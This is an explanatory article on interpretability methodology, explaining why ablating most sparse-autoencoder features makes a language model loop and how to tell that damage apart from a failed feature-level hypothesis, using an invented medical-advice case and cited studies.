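# Repetitive output after ablating most sparse-autoencoder features: telling capability damage from a failed hypothesis

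## Sparse autoencoders, ablation and the two readings of a failed test

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal computations. One of its main tools for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called features, or latents in some papers. When a model refuses a request, for example, researchers look for features that are active at that moment and propose that those features produce the refusal. A proposal that links a set of features to a behaviour in this way is a feature-level account. Researchers commonly test such an account by ablation, which means switching features off and observing what the model does. The test is hard to interpret when the ablated model stops writing sensible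 text and repeats a few words until it reaches the length limit.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher believes that twelve features, in a dictionary of 16,384, make a model end its answers to medical questions with advice to see a doctor. To show that these twelve are enough, she switches off the other 16,372 and asks the model fifty medical questions. Each answer is the phrase "of the patient of the patient", repeated up to the limit of 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A script that searches the answers for advice to see a doctor finds none. Her hypothesis may be wrong, or switching off the other features may have damaged the model's ability to write a coherent answer of any kind.

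### How a language model produces text

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Researchers call it the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

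The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update transforms the information already at the position. By the last layer, the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can subtract one contribution in the middle of the model and run the later layers on what remains.

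At the last position of the text, the model turns its final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model itself does only this step, called next-token prediction. A decoding rule then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the model gives "doctor" 0.40, "nurse" 0.35 and "pharmacist" 0.25, greedy decoding writes "doctor" every time, and sampling writes it in about two runs out of five. Repeating a greedy run on the same prompt therefore adds no information, but sampled texts vary, so several runs are needed. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, removed features from models that were writing stories and used another rule, contrastive search, to reduce repetition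 and broken outputs.

Under any of these rules, the chosen token becomes part of the next input. If the ablation stays in force during generation, it affects every step, and each step after the first also depends on tokens chosen under ablation. This feedback can cause a damaged model to settle into a loop.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE of the kind at issue here attaches to the residual stream at one layer. Its first half, the encoder, takes the vector x and computes an activation for each feature. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the activation of feature j is

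zⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · x + cⱼ)

where wⱼ and cⱼ are learned weights and a learned offset, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The second half, the decoder, builds an approximation of x from the activations:

x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j and b is a constant vector. Both are fixed after training, so only the activations change from token to token. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which drives most of them to exactly zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replace the penalty with an encoder that keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to zero.

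The approximation is never perfect. What it misses is the error term, e = x − x̂, so that

x = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ + e

holds exactly, and this is the form in which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use it. The error term can be sizeable. In their SAEs it accounted for 1–15% of the variance of x, and the reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65%, which leaves room for an error of up to 35%. Nor is there any guarantee that e is mere noise. It may carry information that the model uses and that no feature in the dictionary represents.

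Only a small fraction of a dictionary's features are active on a given token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each of them fewer than 300 were active on an average token. That is less than 0.03% of even the smallest dictionary. The count is similar in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of model components that uses, at each layer, the SAE whose average is closest to 100 active features per token. How much an ablation takes out of the model therefore depends on how many active features it removes, and the percentage of the dictionary ablated is a poor measure of that. Most of the 16,372 features in the invented case were already at zero, so switching them off changed nothing.

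### Removal tests and isolation tests

To ablate a component is to replace its contribution with something uninformative, such as zero or the component's average over a dataset. With zero as the replacement, ablating a set A of features means subtracting their part of the sum:

x′ = x − Σ zⱼdⱼ, summed over the features in A

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ablate SAE features this way and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls. The subtraction leaves e unchanged, which affects the result, as does setting features to zero rather than to an average.

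A removal test ablates the features that the account names, and bears on whether they are necessary for the behaviour. An isolation test keeps those features and ablates every other feature in the dictionary, and bears on whether they are sufficient. Barez and colleagues define a set S as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when S is removed, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only S is active. If the account of the twelve features is right, medical answers in the removal test should no longer end with advice to see a doctor. The answers should otherwise stay much as they were, though researchers often leave this second prediction unstated. In the isolation test, the advice should still appear.

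The isolation test removes far more than the removal test. Suppose 100 features are active on a token and three of them belong to the twelve. The removal test subtracts those three contributions and leaves 97, while the isolation test subtracts the 97 and leaves three. On a token where none of the twelve is active, such as a comma early in an answer, the removal test changes nothing at that position, while the isolation test subtracts all 100 contributions and leaves only b + e. This removes whatever information those features carried to the later layers about the language of the text, the topic or the state of the sentence. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the general point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations on this prompt represent that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the text is stating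 a fact about a location, and an ablation disturbs the model if the ablated activations matter to any of these.

Passing a removal test does not imply passing an isolation test, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. If either of two components can produce a behaviour (an OR gate), each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so removing one leaves the behaviour intact. If the behaviour needs both (an AND gate), each is necessary but neither is sufficient. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against the common mistake of intervening on a set of components, seeing the behaviour change and concluding that the set is the mechanism, when other pathways may be equally sufficient. A failed removal test therefore does not refute an account that claims only sufficiency, and a failed isolation test does not refute one that claims only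 necessity.

Both tests have established counterparts in the study of circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a particular task. Marks and colleagues replace everything outside a circuit C with its average and compute a score they call faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything ablated, and m measures performance on the task, for instance how much higher the model scores the right verb form than the wrong one. If that difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 0.75. Completeness is the same ratio for what remains when the circuit itself is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same two scores, with a perfect circuit having a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

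A preference between two verb forms is much easier to measure in a damaged model than a behaviour in free text, because the model still gives "is" and "are" some probability each and the researcher can compare them. An isolation test on free text needs the ablated model to write well enough, for a hundred tokens or more, for the behaviour to appear. In the invented case, the model presumably gives no advice to see a doctor when everything is ablated, so m(∅) is zero. It gives none with the twelve features kept either, so faithfulness is also zero. The ratio shows that keeping the twelve features did no better than keeping nothing, but it doesn't show why.

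The usual test of sufficiency is also much less demanding than the definition. Read literally, "only S is active" requires S to run the language model alone. In the procedure that Barez and colleagues attach to the definition, the researcher runs the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, copies in the activations of S from an input that has it, and checks whether the behaviour emerges. Everything outside S keeps working, on ordinary text. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) likewise prefers swapping to ablating everything else, on the ground that "everything else" is difficult to define, especially for a single component.

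### Two readings of a collapsed output

The fifty looping answers can be read in two ways. The first is that the account is wrong and the twelve features do not produce the advice to see a doctor. The second is that the model lost its general ability to continue a text (capability damage) because nearly all its active features were removed. A model that cannot write a sentence cannot give the advice, whichever features are responsible for it, so in that case the result would not count for or against the account.

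There is one version of the account that the experiment does refute. If the claim was that the twelve features, with every other feature off, make this model write the advice, then the claim is false. But hardly anyone would defend it, since it requires a dozen features to carry English syntax as well as a medical caution. The claim worth testing is that these features bring the advice about in a model that otherwise works. If *that* claim is false, one would expect fluent medical answers that stop short of the advice, and the researcher did not see those. The loop points to damage whether the account is true or false. What remains open is whether anything besides the damage kept the advice away, and if a loop is about as probable under a true account as under a false one, seeing it should barely move anyone's confidence. (Both readings can of course be right together, since a false account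 does nothing to protect the model from the ablation.)

Repetitive output can also make a removal test look successful when it isn't. Suppose the researcher now suspects a much larger set of 4,000 features related to medicine and caution, removes them, and gets loops again. Her script finds advice in none of the fifty answers, down from 46 in the intact model. The account predicted zero, so a results table showing "46 → 0" looks like a clean success. The same text and score therefore seem to refute sufficiency in the first experiment and confirm necessity in the second, but neither experiment has tested the account. A count of how often a behaviour occurs is zero whether the model writes fluently without the behaviour or fails to write fluent text at all.

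Survival of the behaviour can mislead too. In a removal test, the behaviour can survive even if the hypothesis is right, because the model may have a second route to it, as in the OR gate, or the error term may still carry what the researcher believes she has subtracted. In an isolation test, it can survive even if the hypothesis is wrong, because the error term may produce it. Automated scoring can also give false passes. If the twelve kept features push the model towards the word "doctor", the damaged model may repeat "see a doctor" for 200 tokens, and a script that searches for that phrase will report a perfect score. The problem is worse when the behaviour is an omission. A model tested for never naming a competitor's product will pass on every looping answer unless the loop happens to contain the name.

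## Why removing most features makes a model repeat itself

An isolation test that keeps only twelve of 16,384 features removes nearly everything that distinguishes one position in the text from another. The later layers then receive almost the same input at every position, so the model keeps choosing the same continuation. Published measurements support separate steps of this explanation, but no study appears to have traced the whole sequence in a model with nearly all its features ablated. The explanation as a whole is therefore an inference.

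### From lost context to a repeated token

At each position, the isolation test leaves only the constant vector b, any of the twelve kept features that are active, and the error term e, unless the researcher drops e too. Later layers cannot recover the lost information from earlier positions, because the ablation removes features at those positions too, and information from lower layers can reach higher layers only through the residual stream.

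What happens next depends on normalisation. Most transformers rescale the vector before each attention or MLP block reads it. A common version, RMSNorm, works as follows (leaving out a learned weight for each entry):

norm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

Here d is the number of entries in the vector x, and ‖x‖ is its length. The output has length √d whatever the length of x. If an ablation shortens the vector, normalisation scales up what is left.

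Suppose the vector has three perpendicular parts, with lengths invented for illustration. The ablation removes a part of length 20 and leaves the constant part, of length 6, and a part of length 2 from the kept features. The intact vector has length √(20² + 6² + 2²) ≈ 21.0, and the ablated one has length √(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.3. Dividing each part's length by the vector's length gives that part's share of the normalised vector.

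| Part | Length | Share before ablation | Share after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed features | 20 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Constant | 6 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Kept features | 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

(The squares of the shares, not the shares themselves, add up to 1.) The constant part has the same length as before, but its share has risen from 0.29 to 0.95. The share of the kept features has more than tripled, so the isolation test also amplifies the features under study. This is one way a damaged model can come to repeat "see a doctor" even though the kept features have only a mild influence in normal use.

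The ablation also makes the vectors at different positions more alike. Suppose two positions share the constant part and their other parts are perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, then rises from 36/440 ≈ 0.08 in the intact model to 36/40 = 0.90 after the ablation. If none of the twelve features is active at either position, only b remains and the cosine is exactly 1.

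If only b remains at every position, the model produces exactly the same probability distribution over the vocabulary at every step, whatever the prompt. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions so far, with weights that add up to 1. When those vectors are all the same, the average is that same vector whatever the weights. (The rotary position encodings of most current models affect only the weights, so they make no difference.) The MLP then receives the same input at every position, so it returns the same output. This repeats in each layer up to the last. Greedy decoding therefore picks the same token at every step, which produces output such as "the the the the".

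The invented model wrote "of the patient of the patient", so some information about the current token must have survived. A small amount is enough to produce this loop. If the next token depends only on the current one, greedy decoding becomes a lookup table in which "of" leads to "the", "the" to "patient" and "patient" back to "of". Because the vocabulary is finite, decoding must eventually return to a token it has already produced, and it then repeats the same cycle forever. Fu and colleagues (2021) used a similar simplification to analyse repetition in ordinary language models. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) objected in *Learning to Break the Loop* that intact models do use long-distance context, but a model that has lost most of its context features may fit the simplification much better.

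The 0.95 applies when the researcher replaces the activation with b plus the kept features. If she instead subtracts the other features and leaves the error term e in place, e gets scaled up too. If e has a length of 8 and is at right angles to the rest, it makes up about 14% of the variance, which is within the range that Marks and colleagues reported. After the ablation, the error term's share is 0.78 and the constant part's is 0.59, and the cosine between two positions is 0.35 instead of 0.90. The positions are no longer nearly identical, but the largest part of the later layers' input is now the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If e carries the identity of the current token, repeated phrases and cycles are likely. If it carries little that the later layers can use, the text may be erratic without looping.

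### How repetition reinforces itself

Even an intact model tends to keep repeating itself once it has started. Xu and colleagues measured this in 2022 on a 750-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They fed the model a sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the token probabilities had risen. The probabilities kept rising almost steadily with each further copy until they reached a ceiling.

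The effect appeared in 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of randomly chosen tokens, so the repeated text doesn't have to make sense. It was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so easily. Consecutive repeated sentences are rare in human writing, making up about 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus that Xu and colleagues used.

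Copying is probably part of the mechanism. Interpretability researchers have described induction heads, which are attention heads that match the current token to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Each repetition in a loop adds another occurrence to match. According to Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Vaidya and colleagues (2023) used attention maps to identify heads and layers that tend to copy the next token.

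*From Loops to Oops* (2024) gives a somewhat different explanation, treating repetition as a fallback under uncertainty. In this account, a model that cannot produce a plausible continuation tends to repeat an earlier sequence, which is at least plausible in that context. In the Pythia family, larger models repeated facts less often and produced more correct facts, but also more hallucinated ones. An ablated model might behave like a weaker model and fall back on repetition, but a comparison between intact models of different sizes is only indirect evidence for that.

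It is unclear how much self-reinforcement contributes to repetition after a near-total ablation. To copy from context, the later layers must tell earlier tokens apart, and the isolation test removes much of the information that would let them do so. In the extreme case, where only b remains, the model would write "the" after any text, so it would loop even without reinforcement. Reinforcement should matter more in a partial ablation, such as removing 4,000 features related to medicine and caution. The model may then still be able to copy but lack the information it would normally use to continue with something new.

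A researcher can separate the two cases by giving the ablated model fluent text it did not write, such as the first hundred tokens of an answer from the intact model. If the most probable next token is the same after every such text, the ablation has flattened the distributions and the repetition does not depend on the preceding text. If the predictions are sensible at first and get worse only once the model continues from its own output, feedback from that output causes much of the repetition.

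### Why sampling may give word salad

The same damage can look different under greedy decoding and sampling. Suppose the ablated model gives "the" a probability of 0.08 at every step and every other token less. Greedy decoding repeats "the" forever, while sampling produces it about once in twelve tokens, mixed with other common words in no order. If the probability is 0.95 instead, sampling also repeats "the", in runs that average about twenty tokens. The output therefore depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the decoding rule. The distribution's entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability and high when many share it, so it roughly indicates whether sampling will produce loops or word salad.

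*Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that self-reinforcement in intact models is marked under greedy decoding and much weaker under stochastic methods. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Sampled text is less probable, so it has less tendency to recur, and a random draw can break out of a loop that the most probable token would continue.

A model that starts repeating itself does not always stop. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen open models prompts with almost no content, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, and sampled 256,000 texts with standard settings. They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated portion made up at least 5% of the output. By that rule, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models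 to 10.3% for Qwen models. More than 96% of the loops continued to the token limit.

These models had lost no features, but their prompts gave them very little information, which is a mild version of what the ablation does. But even the DeepSeek models, which began to loop earliest, started repeating themselves only after about 3,000 characters on average. The invented answers stop at 200 tokens, or roughly 800 characters of English. Ordinary looping of the kind Kwon and Zou observed is therefore a poor explanation for all fifty answers looping from the start.

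### A damaged attention sink

An ablation can break a model by removing context, but it may also remove a few very large activations that the model needs on every input. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, describe single entries of the residual stream that exceed 100 in magnitude and are at least about 1,000 times larger than the median entry. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four of these among some 40,000 entries, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was around 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

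These entries are closely tied to attention sinks, early tokens that absorb a large part of the attention. An attention head has to distribute all of its weight, even when no earlier token is useful to it. In LLaMA2-7B, most of the attention goes to the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after those activations appear. These tokens contribute nearly the same vector to every position. Without the sink, the weight has to go to other tokens, which adds content that the model would normally have ignored.

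Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how much massive activations matter by setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to guessing among five equally likely tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing four activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting the same four to their averages left perplexity at 5.47, and zeroing four median-sized activations did no harm. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations being large, but not on their varying with the text.

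The damage is much smaller in some other models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text are as follows.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
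| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing massive activations raises perplexity more than twelvefold in Gemma-2-2B but only by about 10% in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models this would damage, so a researcher has to check her own model. They did notice a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where massive activations rise sharply in the first layers, stay almost constant, and fall sharply at the end.

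The isolation test subtracts massive activations if features reconstruct them, but they may survive if they are in b or the error term. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) excluded activations with extreme norms when training *Qwen-Scope*, a set of SAEs for Qwen models. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, many of these activations belonged to the first token. Such an SAE gets little training in reconstructing the first token, so the effect of an ablation there is hard to predict.

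The effect also depends on the SAE's layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. An SAE in the middle of the model usually comes after that layer, and when it does, later layers probably won't rebuild the massive activations that the ablation removes.

A fall in the share of attention going to the first token, together with a much shorter vector at that position, would indicate this cause. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), the first token received an average of 0.89 of the attention across ten sentences. Pushing a single channel far enough in the negative direction removed the massive activations and cut that share to about 0.46, so the attention sink weakened a great deal but did not disappear. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise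 found some sink behaviour in a model whose early layers had largely lost their massive activations, and concludes that sinks can exist without them. For this reason, it is worth recording the attention and the vector length separately.

If the text recovers when the researcher leaves the first token out of the ablation, the sink was at least part of the problem. If it doesn't, the sink may be at another token, since massive activations also occur at the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B and on words such as "and" and "of" in Mixtral-8x7B. These experiments measured the harm to prediction directly, using perplexity and benchmark answers, but they did not examine long generated texts, so the link to looping is an inference.

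### Features that are active on most tokens

Most SAE features are active on few tokens, but every dictionary seems to contain some that are active very often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these dense features, which they define as active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether dense features were an accident of SAE training, they removed the directions these features span from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. Dense features therefore seem to represent something in the model itself.

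Several kinds are important for continuing a text:

- Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole input, which a model needs to know to place a full stop.
- Others keep track of the subject under discussion. When the researchers amplified one of these, completions often moved towards a subject that the feature had been active on earlier in the same text.
- In the last layer, some raise or lower the scores of all tokens that begin with a particular letter.

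The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found. An isolation test removes every dense feature that isn't part of the hypothesis. Losing the features that track position and subject would plausibly make a model produce text that neither ends its sentences nor moves on to anything new, but nobody seems to have tested that link directly.

The best evidence of a causal effect concerns entropy. Some dense features point in directions that have almost no effect on the output layer, so they hardly favour any particular token. But they lengthen the vector, so normalisation shrinks its other components and spreads out the token probabilities. Removing such a feature near the end of the model should stretch those components, as in the worked example, and concentrate the probabilities. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed one pair of these features near the output and found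 that the entropy of the next-token distribution fell. The effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation factor at its original value.

If normalisation scales up all the scores by the same factor, the top token stays the same, so lower entropy alone does not make greedy decoding loop. Under sampling, the model will pick that token more often, and its output will look more like greedy output. Losing these features could therefore explain why one damaged model loops under sampling while another produces word salad.

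Rerunning the isolation test with the dense features kept alongside the twelve would show how much the dense features contribute, and it takes little compute. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, the 21 dense features linked to initial letters made up 20% of all dense features, so there are about a hundred in total. Each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they supply more than ten active features on an average token. If restoring them makes the text readable again, much of the damage came from removing general-purpose features, and the researcher can re-examine the medical advice in a model that writes sentences.

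### Ablation at several layers

Some researchers attach an SAE to every layer and ablate features at all of them. This should do more harm than ablating at one layer, though that is an inference and not a measured result. After an ablation at a single layer, the layers above can still compute new features from what remains. Ablating at those layers too removes most of what they compute. The SAEs may also become less reliable, because each encoder receives a vector unlike any in its training data and may produce activations that mean little.

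Small losses at each layer can add up to a large one. If each of ten layers preserved 90% of the information the model needs, and the losses multiplied, about 35% would remain at the end. Real losses may not multiply this way, because later layers might compensate for some of them, or a single layer might cause nearly all the damage. Ablating each layer on its own, and then adding layers one at a time, can help tell these cases apart. If the text is readable in every single-layer run and deteriorates gradually as layers are added, accumulation is the likely cause. A sudden collapse when one particular layer is added suggests that the damage comes from that layer, perhaps from its attention sink or dense features.

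### Repetition features

SAE dictionaries also contain features whose activity is linked to repetition, so an ablation might produce loops by making these features more active. Yao and colleagues searched for such features in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first identified the layers that contribute most to continuing a string such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" with another "Jack". In those layers, they amplified one feature at a time while the model answered questions, and scored each answer for repeated words. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if amplifying it gave a score of 0.4 or more.

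On questions that ask for lists, GPT2-small had a repeat score of 0.37. Amplifying all the repetition features in layer 9 raised it to 0.72, and deactivating them lowered it to 0.19. In Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying the repetition features in layer 24 raised the score from 0.28 to 0.62, and deactivating them lowered it to 0.19. Amplifying the same number of other features had little effect.

The increases are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers selected the features for raising this same score when amplified, and drew the comparison features from those that stayed below the threshold. The decreases are more informative because the selection did not guarantee them, but they are large only where the model already repeated itself often. On ordinary factual questions, deactivating the features in GPT2-small lowered the score only from 0.18 to 0.17.

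Deng and colleagues avoided this circularity by selecting features by their activity. They collected texts in which a Qwen model had started looping on its own, and compared each feature's activation at the first and last occurrences of a repeated token. Because the token is the same, a difference is more likely to come from the repetition than from the token itself. Some features' activations rose sharply around the start of the loop and stayed high, but remained near zero in normal answers. In Qwen3-8B, amplifying these features made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in texts prone to it.

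Deng and colleagues found that the features active in pathological loops were also active during harmless repetition, such as when the model repeated a user's question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice test. They had expected the two kinds of repetition to involve different features. High activity in these features therefore doesn't show that they started an ablated model's loop, since a loop that began for some other reason would activate them too.

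Repetition features may have started the loop if they become active before the first repeated phrase. If they become active only afterwards, they can at most be keeping it going. Suppressing them during the ablated run is a stronger test. If the model then writes fluent answers, the features were a cause of the loop. If it stops repeating itself but writes incoherent text, the ablated model was unable to write a coherent answer with or without the loop.

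In the isolation test on the twelve features, repetition features at the ablated layer cannot be causing the loops, because the test removes their contributions along with everything else. Repetition features at other layers still could be. The removal test on 4,000 features probably leaves the repetition features in place, so they may contribute to the loops there.

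## Setting up the ablation

The loops in the invented case came from one way of running the isolation test. The researcher could have kept or dropped the error term, replaced the ablated features with zeros or averages, and ablated every position or only some. Any of these choices can determine whether the model writes sentences or repeats a phrase, so they affect what the result means.

### Keeping or dropping the error term

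To ablate a set A of features, a researcher can subtract their contributions from the original vector, or substitute a reconstruction built from the remaining features:

subtraction: x′ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ + e

substitution: x′ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ

Both sums run over the features outside A. If A is empty, subtraction returns x exactly, so any change in the text comes from the removed features. Substitution returns x̂, so the model runs on an approximation even before the researcher ablates anything.

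Substitution is still the stricter test of sufficiency, because it rules out e as the source of the advice. But dropping e can damage the model. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, and tested circuits for choosing the right verb form. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score a circuit of any size could reach. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in *RelP*, but they used the same SAEs and model, so their result adds little about other models.

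The difference is plausible because an attention or MLP output is only one layer's addition to the residual stream, and the rest of the stream passes around it. A reconstruction of the residual stream, however, replaces everything the lower layers have passed on, so later layers lose whatever the SAE misses.

Some circuit studies take a middle course and treat the error term as a separate component. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* follows Marks and colleagues in including an error term in a circuit if its estimated effect on the task is large enough. This shows how much the circuit depends on something that no feature explains. Six runs would give similar information about the twelve-feature account.

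| Features kept | Error term kept | Error term dropped |
|---|---|---|
| All | Should match the intact model | Damage from the reconstruction alone |
| The twelve | Isolation test by subtraction | Isolation test by substitution |
| None | What the error term does alone | What the constant b does alone |

If the model already loops when all features are kept and the reconstruction error e is dropped, the SAE's reconstruction is too poor to substitute for the original activations in an isolation test. If the model gives the advice with e alone, then getting the advice with e and the twelve features is no evidence that those features produce it.

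In a removal test, subtraction is usually the better choice because it changes little else. The behaviour may survive through the error term e, but it doesn't always. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance on verb forms by ablating only a few features, with every error term left in place.

### Choosing a replacement value

Setting an ablated feature to zero removes its contribution entirely. Mean ablation holds the feature at its average over some dataset, and resampling gives it the activation it had in another, randomly chosen text. Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's loss on a dataset as low as possible. With a replacement value vⱼ for each feature, subtraction becomes

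x′ = x − Σ (zⱼ − vⱼ)dⱼ, summed over the features in A

and zero ablation is the case where every vⱼ is 0.

Choosing between zero and mean ablation can reverse a result. An independent researcher trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find out which attention head drives this feature, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 short sequences that each contained a repeated token. Setting head 3's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, which looked like a circuit of one head and one feature. But setting the same output to its mean raised the activation by 7%, and under mean ablation no head changed it by more than about 14%.

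This informal experiment covered one layer of one model, and it measured the effect of heads on a feature, not the effect of features on text. The two methods also sometimes agreed. When the experimenter ablated head 6, a different feature fell by about 30% under both. Still, the experiment shows that a single setting can determine whether the results support a causal claim.

Either number could be misleading. An attention head's output is normally never exactly zero, so the 57% from zero ablation may be the model's response to an unfamiliar input. Mean ablation is also flawed, because the mean was computed from the same sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 writes much the same vector whenever a token repeats, the mean includes part of that vector, and mean ablation leaves that part in place. The 7% is therefore compatible with head 3 contributing to the feature.

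Zero is a much more natural value for a single SAE feature than for an attention head, since most features are at zero on most tokens. Marks and colleagues set 55 features of Pythia-70M to zero to stop a classifier from using gender to guess a person's profession. The classifier's accuracy on professions rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, so the model still worked. But setting nearly all features to zero at once gives the later layers a vector with almost no active features, which they never receive in normal use.

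#### What mean ablation keeps

Mean ablation removes only what varies across a dataset. Marks and colleagues used sentences built from templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and averaged each component separately at each position. The average at the last position still contains whatever the sentences have in common there, including that a verb comes next, but not whether a particular subject is singular or plural. Keeping the shared information protects the ablated model's output, but it also limits what the test can show. A circuit that passes can choose between "has" and "have" in a model that already has all the other information it needs to produce a verb.

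Answers to medical questions don't line up by position, so the researcher would need to average each feature's activation across all positions. What mean ablation keeps of a feature depends on how often the feature is active. A dense feature that is active on 60% of tokens, with an average strength of 5 when active, has a mean of 3, so mean ablation keeps much of its usual contribution. A rare feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens with a strength of 20 has a mean of 0.02, so mean ablation keeps practically none of its contribution.

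Mean ablation can therefore prevent damage from losing a steady contribution, but neither it nor any other constant can restore the information that distinguishes one position from another. In the isolation test, the 16,372 ablated features together add one fixed vector at every position, whether the researcher uses zeros, means or optimal constants, so only the kept features and the error term still vary. If the loops occur because positions have become too similar, a better constant may change the repeated phrase without stopping the repetition.

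The dataset used to compute the averages matters as much as the decision to use averages. Averages over medical answers keep the features that mark a text as medical near their usual level for such answers. If the model then gives the advice, the twelve features are sufficient only when other features already supply a medical context. Averages over ordinary text remove more of that context, so the same result would support a broader claim, but the ablation is more likely to damage the model.

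In a removal test, computing the mean over the wrong dataset can preserve the behaviour. Suppose one of the twelve features has an activation of 8 during the last ten tokens of a hundred-token answer and zero elsewhere. Its mean over such answers is 0.8, so mean ablation weakens it at the end but activates it slightly everywhere else. If the model still gives the advice, the feature may still have caused it. Averaging over answers that contain no such advice avoids most of this problem.

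Optimal constants carry a similar risk. If the researcher fits them to answers that usually end with the advice, the fitted vector may itself make the advice more likely. She should fit them on other text and check what the model outputs when she uses the new vector without any of the kept features.

#### Resampling and swapping

Resampling avoids artificial values, but it brings in content from another text. If the researcher copies 97 active features from a token in a recipe, the later layers receive a realistic combination, but the model might write fluently about onions and give no medical advice. If she draws each feature from a different text, each value is realistic on its own, but they form an unrealistic combination.

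Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) discuss this trade-off in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which studies circuits in small models trained on Python code. A strict test would require that any component outside the circuit can take any value it has in the training data without harming the task. In their early results, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They therefore used mean ablation, arguing that unusual activations should hurt a circuit's score far more often than help it. If so, a failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because a low score under mean ablation may reflect the unusual activations and not the hypothesis.

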